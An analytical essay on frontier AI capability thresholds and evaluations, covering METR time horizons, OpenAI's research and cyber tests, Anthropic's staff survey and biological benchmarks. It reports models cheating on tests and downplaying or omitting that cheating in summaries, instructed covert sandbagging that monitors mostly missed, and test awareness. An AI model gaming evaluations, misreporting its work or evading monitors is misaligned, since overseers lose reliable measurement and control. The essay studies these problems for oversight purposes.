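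Analytical choices also matter more at this end of the scale. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its horizon estimates fell by up to 20 percent for recent models and changed less for older ones.

The human times add another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data without treating those times as exact. The doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by about as much as one person's time differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. For a five-hour estimate, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about two hours to eleven and a half, a range wider than Anthropic's whole band.

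A forecaster can therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any point on it, but judging when the trend crosses a fixed threshold depends on individual points. The resulting error in dates is still tolerable. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would move the date of a crossing by about five months in either direction at a doubling every four months, the recent pace that MIT Technology Review attributes to METR.

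Equal growth in time horizons can reflect different amounts of improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rose with task length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore required relatively little improvement in ability, and forecasters who extrapolate from those years should allow for that. Above 30 minutes, Fithian found that each tenfold increase added roughly the same difficulty, so this finding gives less reason to discount the growth since 2025.

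### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

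| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Beyond 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

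For most purposes the lowest figure is the most useful, because an employer who assigns a task wants it done. Someone worried about loss of control might interpret the figures differently, since finding an unguarded way around a restriction is close to what the replication thresholds were meant to detect. Under either interpretation, 270 hours does not measure how much work the model could do.

Although the standard measure of autonomy failed for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI Self-Improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not alter its conclusions.

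METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new results on 20 November, and their title describes the abilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

### Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI no longer has a general autonomy threshold, but its Critical threshold for cybersecurity still requires autonomy. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. A model that only helped a skilled hacker would not meet either condition, however much it helped.

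On 7 August, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming Astra model. The 1 September determination that GPT-6 Astra had met the threshold is much better evidence of ability than this precautionary statement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases the determination mainly on trials against two real, well-protected targets. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, then supervised it only for safety and to validate the results. They could not offer knowledge or ideas or steer the research. In one trial, the model succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked the model to adapt its work, which took another 12 hours. The other trial took 12 hours.

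These are long stretches of unaided work, and the ban on hints makes them more convincing than demonstrations in which a person quietly keeps the model away from dead ends. The only human contribution in the longer trial was noticing that the first success fell short of the real target. The hours also cannot be read as time horizons, because they record how long the model ran, while METR's scale is based on how long a human expert would have needed.

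Whether two targets amount to "many" is a matter of judgement, and outside results were mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 30 percent on medium challenges, 39 percent on hard ones and zero on the most difficult class. These results suggest that Astra was near the edge of the definition, not far beyond it, but they do not refute the determination, since a different setup might have led the model to perform better. In its public summary, OpenAI says the model can work "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker than "without human intervention".

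### Autonomy in one field and in others

The Critical designation complicates the contrast between weapons and autonomy thresholds because it is both. It concerns a means of attack, but a model can reach it only by working alone. A threshold based on a novice's uplift doesn't require the model to work alone, since the novice can supply the persistence while the model supplies the knowledge. Forecasters need to know whether a threshold requires unaided work, and its subject does not reliably indicate this.

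The model hacked unaided for 29 hours, and how much this implies about other work depends on where its persistence came from. Some of that persistence must be general, because the model had to keep to a goal, abandon approaches that were not working and build on partial results, as a researcher must. But hacking also provides unusually clear feedback, because an attack either works or does not. A model can learn from millions of such outcomes in training and can check its own progress during the task. Much of research engineering offers similar feedback, for instance when a program runs faster or a model trains to a better score, but choosing which question to study does not.

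Astra's abilities were uneven. OpenAI placed it at the top level for cybersecurity, but its score on a test of debugging research experiments was below the mark that would indicate High, the lower level, in AI Self-Improvement. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High in November. This order is compatible with hacking being an early sign of research ability, but it is one case, and High requires only the equivalent of a good assistant.

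METR's other results point the same way. It found time horizons growing exponentially in other fields too, but from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models did worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation of AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the models' designs clearly useful.

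*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google with the length that METR's trend would predict. At an 80 percent success rate, the predicted length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

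Those ratios probably overstate the shortfall. Naam converted scores from a different index to METR's scale instead of using METR's own measurements for these models, and small conversion errors grow large on an exponential scale. The two sets of tasks are also timed differently, since employees who know a project finish in an hour what might take METR's newcomers most of a day. But even if three-quarters of the gap came from such differences, the predictions would still be eight to ten times too long.

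A model's ability to hack for long periods without help is therefore decent evidence that it can do the same, or soon will, in other fields where a computer can check the result. Those fields include a good deal of AI research, so the designation should count for more in a forecast than a determination about whether a model helps novices. It is much weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement, knowing an organisation or dealing with people, which makes up a large part of the economy.

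## How developers test for automated AI research

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI Self-Improvement if it helps every researcher at the company as much as a good mid-career engineering assistant would. To measure that directly, OpenAI would have to give two groups of researchers the same work for months, with one group using the model and the other using 2024 tools. OpenAI instead picks skills that such an assistant would need, collects problems that test them, and sets indicative thresholds for the scores, which takes far fewer resources. A model could do well on all the problems and still help researchers little, for instance because they spend most of their time on other kinds of work.

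### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI introduced its current set of tests with GPT-5.6 in mid-2026 and used it again for GPT-6 Astra in September. In the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping older tests. Scores on Monorepo-Bench, in which models make requested changes to code, were getting too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Another test, OPQA, contained some problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

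The debugging test is the closest to everyday research. OpenAI collected 41 bugs from its own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. The test includes six auditing tasks, in which the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without hints about what to look for. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 78.05 percent, equivalent to 32 out of 41, and that this was below the indicative threshold for High. Solving one more bug would have added 2.4 points. If the 41 were a random sample of the bugs OpenAI's researchers encounter, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 88 percent, so narrowly missing the threshold would be almost the same evidence as narrowly passing it.

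OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of research ability because it takes a lot of searching through code and results but no new infrastructure. If that is right, a model should pass this test before it can do the rest of an assistant's job, and Astra's failure was more informative than a pass would have been. The test is also easier than live research in one respect, because researchers had already found every bug in the set. In a new experiment, a disappointing result may come from a bug or from a bad idea, and someone has to work out which.

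The second test, KernelGen 1P, concerns kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. The model must write a correct kernel for OpenAI's own hardware that runs faster than a baseline. It gets reference materials and a set of tests, and it receives no credit for tricks such as moving the computation to an ordinary processor or faking the timing. OpenAI judged that Astra performed strongly. This skill contributes directly to AI progress because faster kernels get more out of the same chips. If one kernel takes up 30 percent of a training run's time and a model doubles its speed, the run finishes in 85 percent of the original time. In practice, an engineer must first identify which kernel is worth improving, but in the test OpenAI has already chosen it.

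In the third test, NanoGPT, the model has a single H100, a widely used AI chip, and a program that trains a small language model. It must change the program so that training reaches a target level of accuracy at predicting text as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the baseline time that it saves:

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

OpenAI limits the score to between 0 and 1, so a model that makes training slower gets 0. If the baseline takes 100 minutes and the model cuts it to 40, the score is (100 − 40) / 100 = 0.60. The best human solution scores 0.7238, which on the same baseline means finishing in about 27.6 minutes.

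The score understates differences near the top. To find how many times faster training has become, divide 1 by (1 − score):

| Training time (baseline 100 minutes) | Score | Times faster than baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 40 minutes | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 27.6 minutes (best human solution) | 0.7238 | 3.6 |
| 10 minutes | 0.90 | 10.0 |

A model that scores 0.60 would have to cut its remaining time by almost a third to match the human record, though the gap in score is only 12 points. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. It is hard to say how much of such a result is discovery, because the GPT-5.6 card links to a November 2024 record from a public speed contest, and a model's training data may have included that solution or later ones.

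PostTrainBench Lite tests post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one. The model under test receives a small open model, one H100 GPU, internet access and five hours to raise the small model's score on a given benchmark. The task includes choosing the data and training method and deciding when to change approach. OpenAI runs 12 versions of the test, pairing three small models with four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and software tool use. The score is the share of the gap closed between the raw small model and a reference version that has already had instruction training. If the raw model gets 20, the reference gets 60 and the newly trained version gets 50, the score is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. Scores are capped at 1, so the test doesn't distinguish a version that beats the reference from one that matches it.

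This test comes closest to measuring research judgement, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed a weakness there, often falling back on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI also found that at higher reasoning effort, its models sometimes tuned too closely to the benchmark, which it called a poor research decision. Yet The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly loose prompt. An OpenAI researcher said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. The demonstration was much closer to the real job than a five-hour test on one chip. But it was a single success that OpenAI chose to present, so it is poor evidence of how often the model would succeed at similar work.

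The last test, MLE-Bench Revised, has 72 problems in the style of Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. One comes from a 2025 contest on modelling living cells. The model may submit up to three times and use its results on the hidden test data to improve its entry. OpenAI scores the entry by its percentile in a pool of good solutions, which it generated beforehand using extra computing power. A score of 60 percent means that the entry beat 60 percent of those solutions, not 60 percent of human competitors. The score also depends on how strong the pool is.

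### Choosing directions and running large experiments

In all five tests, someone at OpenAI or in a competition has already set the model's task and the criteria for success. A research assistant can be very useful under those conditions, so the tests cover a fair part of the High threshold. They cover much less of Critical, the level at which a model could do AI research by itself, because a researcher also has to choose a question and recognise when an answer isn't worth pursuing.

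The other large omission is scale. The two tests that involve training language models use one chip each, while developers train their leading models on many thousands. Some problems appear only at that size, and a mistake can waste weeks of computing time. OpenAI acknowledges that its small training test does not show that a model can "design, derisk, and operate" a large training run. None of the tests measures how much faster research goes when people use the model, which bears on both the High and Critical thresholds.

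High scores on these tests would therefore only partly support the argument from breadth. They would show that a model can work for hours on several kinds of engineering if a computer can check the result. Astra's unaided hacking had already suggested something similar.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind also relies on research-engineering tasks. Its framework calls for early warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold. A score at that threshold is meant to show that a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests.

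In 2025, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems from METR that each take a skilled person several hours. One is to speed up a training script without changing the model it produces. The company left out two problems because they required internet access. It gave the model a total of 32 hours per problem, divided into many short attempts. The best attempts scored between 50 and 125 percent of what the best human solutions scored, according to the company's technical report on Gemini 2.5.

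A model that sometimes beat the best human result was still below the alert threshold. The company had set the threshold higher because the people had worked for only eight hours, and human experts would have gone further with more time. That adjustment is reasonable, but the company chose how large to make it. Taking the best of many attempts also favours the model, and this advantage carries over only to research where a script can rank the attempts. Google's researchers could use a model that way on similar problems. Many quick attempts help much less when it takes a month of experiments to tell a good idea from a bad one.

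Results on these tasks are relevant to both of Google DeepMind's levels for AI research, but they aren't enough to determine whether a model has reached either one. The acceleration level depends on whether AI progress has become substantially faster, which scores on fixed tasks don't measure. To assess the automation level, the company needs evidence that a model can do the work of any research team, including deciding what to work on.

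### Anthropic's survey of its staff

Anthropic was the first developer to run out of useful tests. By February 2026 its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so the company decided whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold mainly by surveying 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of modest improvements to the tools around it.

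Anthropic asked employees directly about the threshold as worded, which no task suite had tested. Employees who use a model every day see it lose track of a project, misread a result or need help, and a short test may show none of this. But the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1 percent would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was 45 percent, although those beliefs are very different for a safety decision. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write any number.

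Five of the 16 staff surveyed first gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly. Checking odd answers is normal, but Anthropic checked only those that implied more risk, so any errors in the other direction stayed in the results. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. The survey's title also included the safety level at issue, and staff read in its opening that their answers would help rule that level in or out. METR thought this might have nudged people towards ruling it out.

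METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that anyone had used the model to automate a dangerous field of science. Even a flawless survey could have missed an enormous speedup in AI progress, because staff were judging whether the model could replace people, and such a speedup could happen while people still chose the direction of research.

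### Estimates of productivity

Another approach is to estimate how much more work employees get done with AI. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Asking people about their own productivity has a similar problem. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. A company that asked about speed for its safety assessment would get a much larger estimate than one that asked about value. Controlled experiments don't rely on opinion, but they are becoming harder to run. METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 percent of the developers in its experiment were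 withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small.

These methods come closer than any test to measuring what OpenAI's High threshold describes, which is how much a model helps researchers. They give only indirect evidence about Anthropic's progress criterion, because doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

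*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies also keep routine records, such as how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. If a laboratory's researchers moved from writing code to reviewing it, and then stopped reviewing most of it, that would be fairly direct evidence of automation. Staff could also report this change without imagining how they would have worked in 2024. The figures would still need interpretation, since a laboratory might spend more on chips only because they had become easier to buy.

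### Trends in capability

To test for a threshold based on the pace of progress, Anthropic tracks that pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses results from many benchmarks to place models on one scale. An analyst fits one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models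 are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is fragile because an error in the score at the turning point raises one slope and lowers the other. As an invented example, suppose an index rises from 100 to 119 over the 19 months before October 2025, or one point a month, and then to 141.8 over the next 12 months, or 1.9 points a month. The ratio is 1.9. If the October score should have been 122, because the tests slightly underrated that model, the earlier slope becomes 1.16 points a month, the later one becomes 1.65, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. Correcting a three-point error removes more than half of the apparent acceleration.

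The method also does not identify what caused the acceleration, so METR had to use data on computing power and staffing to estimate how much of it came from AI. METR described its estimate, roughly 80 percent, as substantially uncertain. Because the index consists of benchmarks, it measures progress on well-specified tasks, and a model's score could rise steadily without the model getting any better at deciding what to study.

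Even so, trend analysis is the only method in use that addresses Anthropic's progress criterion directly, and it can detect a speed-up regardless of which research skills caused it. It gives little warning, though, because analysts need several new models before they can fit the second line, and by then the faster progress has already happened.

### Saturation and subjective judgement

OpenAI's new tests may not stay useful for long either. OpenAI described MLE-Bench Revised as closer to saturation than the original, though also more informative, and Astra had reached 78 percent on the debugging test within months of its introduction. Each replacement also interrupts the record of scores. Forecasters most want the rate of improvement, but they cannot calculate it by comparing GPT-5.6's score on the new tests with an older model's score on Monorepo-Bench.

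Anthropic's experience suggests what happens when replacement tests aren't ready in time. The company moved from tests with clear answers but doubtful relevance to methods that bear directly on the threshold but depend far more on opinion. This tied its decisions more closely to the threshold but made them harder for anyone else to check. Two determinations made a year apart under the same wording may also rest on quite different kinds of evidence, so an observer who sees the answer change from "no" to "yes" has to ask how much of the change came from the method.

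### Models that recognise tests

All of the scored tests rely on the model trying to do well. A model that can detect that it is being tested and has some reason to look weak could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In November 2026, three researchers at METR compared 19 alignment tests with 36 ability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish them. A model that can do this could behave well on alignment tests and sandbag on ability tests.

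Evaluators often look for signs of test awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate might be good news, but Apollo warned that the newer model may recognise tests just as often without writing it down.

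OpenAI's experiments with Astra make the second possibility harder to dismiss. The company told Astra to do badly on Monorepo-Bench, the coding test it had just retired from its AI research set, and to avoid detection. A monitor that checked the model's written reasoning for sandbagging caught none of it. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also covers the model's actions, caught 2.1 percent. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". GPT-5.6 Sol did not sandbag on that test even when told to.

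Astra was following instructions in these experiments, and OpenAI did not report that it held back on the AI research tests. Still, the finding makes Astra's debugging score, which was below the indicative threshold, weaker evidence of low ability, because a low score is convincing only if the developer can rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming. Measures of what staff accomplish are less exposed to this problem, because a model that also held back in daily work would make those figures look weak but would not be speeding up research by much.

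Cheating can inflate scores. The British government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine learning problems with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. The model often cheated, called this cheating in its reasoning, and then played it down or left it out when it summarised its work for the user. OpenAI uses another model to look for invalid strategies in the post-training test and gives a zero when it finds one, so those scores depend partly on how well that model identifies invalid strategies.

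### Who checks the results

OpenAI involved outside experts much less in assessing AI research ability than in assessing weapons risks. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports outside evaluations by SecureBio in biology and Irregular in cybersecurity, but names no outside evaluator for AI Self-Improvement. The card for GPT-5.6 had included an outside evaluation in that category, METR's time-horizon study, so the card for the more capable model again lacked one. METR's list of its model evaluations, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, contains no GPT-6 model. The latest entry is for Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

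Part of the reason is probably practical. Anyone with the right expertise can write virology questions, but OpenAI's debugging test uses its own confidential experiments, and its kernel test requires OpenAI's hardware. Outsiders can't repeat those tests, though they can run their own on a released model, as METR and Epoch AI have done. However, METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 study as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

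Outside scrutiny of Anthropic grew a great deal during 2026. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic supplied documents and answered questions, and it could have vetoed publication. From August to October, METR spent 11 weeks assessing whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

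METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. Outside experts have therefore examined the question at one company, but other experts could not check their work from the published version.

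The access changed what outsiders learned. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the danger of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already over Anthropic's early warning threshold.

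## What biological and chemical thresholds measure

Developers measure how much models help with biological and chemical weapons more rigorously than they measure AI research ability. They can compare models' scores with those of human experts, and outside groups test some models before release. But a well-tested threshold can still be a poor guide to transformative AI. Its value to a forecaster depends on what a model must be able to do to cross it, which differs greatly between thresholds for helping novices and thresholds for helping experts.

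### Help for novices and help for experts

The lower thresholds concern people without specialist training who want to make a known type of weapon, and a model can reach them just by giving advice. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it meaningfully helps novices create known severe threats. *CB Threat Models* summarizes Anthropic's equivalent, CB-1, as covering people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model reaches Google DeepMind's version if it substantially increases the ability of a "low-resourced actor" to cause mass casualties.

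The higher thresholds concern new kinds of weapons and help for experts or states. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, later referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic revised it in May 2026, and according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that saved an expert team months of work could have met the old threshold without meeting the new one. Like some of the AI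 research thresholds, CB-2 now depends on whether a model can replace experts, so crossing it would be better evidence of what the model can do by itself.

### What the tests ask

OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists pick up by doing experiments and seldom write down. Its tests for High therefore focus on troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures. The virology test has 322 questions, each of which describes a problem and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 percent.

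For the Critical threshold, OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help design something new. In the current tests, the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Most of these results are unpublished, so the model cannot have memorised them. The table gives OpenAI's September 2026 scores for GPT-6 Astra, and the figures in brackets count refused questions as correct.

| Level | What the model must do | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
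|---|---|---|---|
| High | Identify all the true statements about a virology problem | 31% | 56% (63%) |
| High | Correct errors in published procedures | 54% | 41% (45%) |
| High | Answer questions about hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63% (90%) |
| High | Correct errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% (63%) |
| Critical | Predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
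| Critical | Predict how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Predict and rank cell entry by virus proteins | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Critical | Predict mutations in evolving bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 |

Astra passed three of the four novice tests, but one of those passes depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. On the 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, and it needed 48 to pass. Counting every refusal as correct gives 54, the highest score it could have had. Ignoring the refused questions gives 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is still above the 80 percent needed to pass. The result is therefore probably right, but training a model to refuse more or fewer questions can change these scores substantially without changing its knowledge.

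The larger problem is that OpenAI sets most of the passing scores by how well scientists with doctorates answer written questions, whereas the threshold is about what a novice can do in a laboratory. A novice with excellent advice may still contaminate the samples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) acknowledges this gap, describing the information in its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm.

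Uplift trials measure the effect more directly by giving novices real laboratory work and comparing those who have a model with those who don't. These trials take a long time, and their results can be ambiguous, as Anthropic found. OpenAI acknowledges that further trials could overturn its High rating for Astra.

### The designations of 2025

The three companies issued their biological warnings within about three months of one another, all as a precaution. Anthropic was first, releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Its policy required these stricter safeguards unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold, and Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older ASL-2 standard, so at that point the designation did distinguish between its models.

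The timing of the activation depended partly on preparation. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began putting the safeguards in place while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not require them. A company with safeguards ready can act cautiously sooner than one that would have to delay a product to put them in place.

OpenAI first applied its High rating in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and carry out tasks. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way in August. OpenAI said in its 2025 system cards, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. More than a year later, it was still treating the rating as precautionary for Astra.

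Google DeepMind reported on 1 August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge, in some scenarios and at some stages, to reach the alert threshold for its lower level. The company added safeguards but said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the level itself. This early warning is an even weaker statement than OpenAI's "treated as High". Anthropic's later finding on Claude Mythos Preview was firmer. *CB Threat Models* reports that the model likely crossed CB-1 and that it could save even experts substantial time.

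Companies have not always treated doubts about AI research capabilities the way they treated doubts about weapons. When Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4's weapons capabilities, it activated the safeguards. It had similar doubts about Claude Opus 4.6's AI research capabilities but determined that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4, though it still published a report on the risk of sabotage. Biological designations may therefore have come first partly because companies needed less evidence to make them, since the possible harm was immediate and the safeguards were nearly ready.

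### A rating that stopped changing

By July 2026, even OpenAI's smallest new model had a High rating in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives that rating to the flagship Sol, the mid-priced Terra and the fast, cheap Luna, but rates none of them High in AI Self-Improvement. The biology rating therefore doesn't distinguish between models that OpenAI sells for quite different kinds of work.

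GPT-6.2 Astra had the same biological rating in November 2026 that GPT-5 had in August 2025. During those 15 months, OpenAI's best models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity and reached High in AI Self-Improvement. A forecaster who followed only the biological rating would have missed both changes.

The rating probably stopped being useful because a model needs little besides knowledge to reach the threshold. Once models could answer hard troubleshooting questions better than most specialists, further improvement could not change their rating unless they reached the much higher Critical level. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four novice tests because they may be saturated.

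Scores on the underlying tests are somewhat more informative than the rating, but recent ones have changed little. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the latest model before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61 percent on a virology test, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra and far above an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. The model improved modestly on a test about human pathogens and did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in biological ability. Mowshowitz read OpenAI's own results similarly, finding a slight decline on the novice tests and a small net gain on the expert ones.

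In the same release, OpenAI found that AI Self-Improvement had reached High. Supporters of the claim can cite this as a case where a model became a much better research assistant while its biological scores barely changed. I think that is partly right, but the flat scores are also a reason not to read too much into the model crossing the AI research threshold. If the argument from breadth is correct, a model that has become much better at research in general should also become better at predicting experiments and designing biological molecules. The small gain there suggests that much of the improvement was specific to software and machine learning.

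 The flat scores are therefore a reason to keep watching biology, even for a forecaster who ignores the High rating.

### Why the answer depends on the user

Two developers could test the same model and disagree about whether it crosses a biological threshold because they assume different users and different obstacles. Suppose a harmful project has four stages, and a novice has a 50 percent chance of getting through each of three stages but only a 5 percent chance at the other. The novice's chance of completing the project is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.6 percent. If a model's advice raises the chance at the hard stage to 50 percent, the overall chance rises tenfold, to about 6 percent. A trained biologist who already had a 50 percent chance at that stage gains nothing from the same advice.

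Now suppose the hard stage is obtaining restricted materials, where advice does not help, and the model raises the chance of success at each of the other three stages from 50 to 75 percent. The novice's overall chance is then about 2 percent, a little over three times what it was without the model. The model's knowledge is the same in both versions. Only the developer's theory of where projects fail has changed, and outsiders often can't examine that theory. Google DeepMind, understandably, keeps its threat models secret to prevent misuse.

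AI research thresholds have a version of this problem, since a model may help a junior engineer more than a senior one. But the users in that case are the company's own staff, whom it can watch at work, while no developer can observe the novices its biological threshold is about.

The causal argument does not apply to help with weapons, so crossing a novice threshold is at most a sign of how much models know. In 2025, a forecaster could learn from the first crossing that models had overtaken many specialists on difficult written questions, but forecasters can learn very little from such crossings now.

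### Expert-level thresholds and automated science

The case for giving biological thresholds more weight as evidence about timelines depends on the expert level. A model that could replace world-leading specialists from the first idea to a working weapon would have to choose a design, plan experiments, interpret failures and try again. Developing a new vaccine or industrial microbe takes much the same work. Such a model would therefore come close to automating a branch of science, which is one way AI could become transformative under Karnofsky's definition, even if AI research itself did not speed up.

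Astra's scores are little evidence that models are near that point. Its predictions explained about 40 percent of the variation in how mutations affected the human protein, against an indicative threshold of 60 percent. On cell entry, it scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, had explained 30 percent of the variation on the protein test and scored 0.43 on cell entry. The two models scored almost the same on the gene-therapy test, at 0.528 and 0.529.

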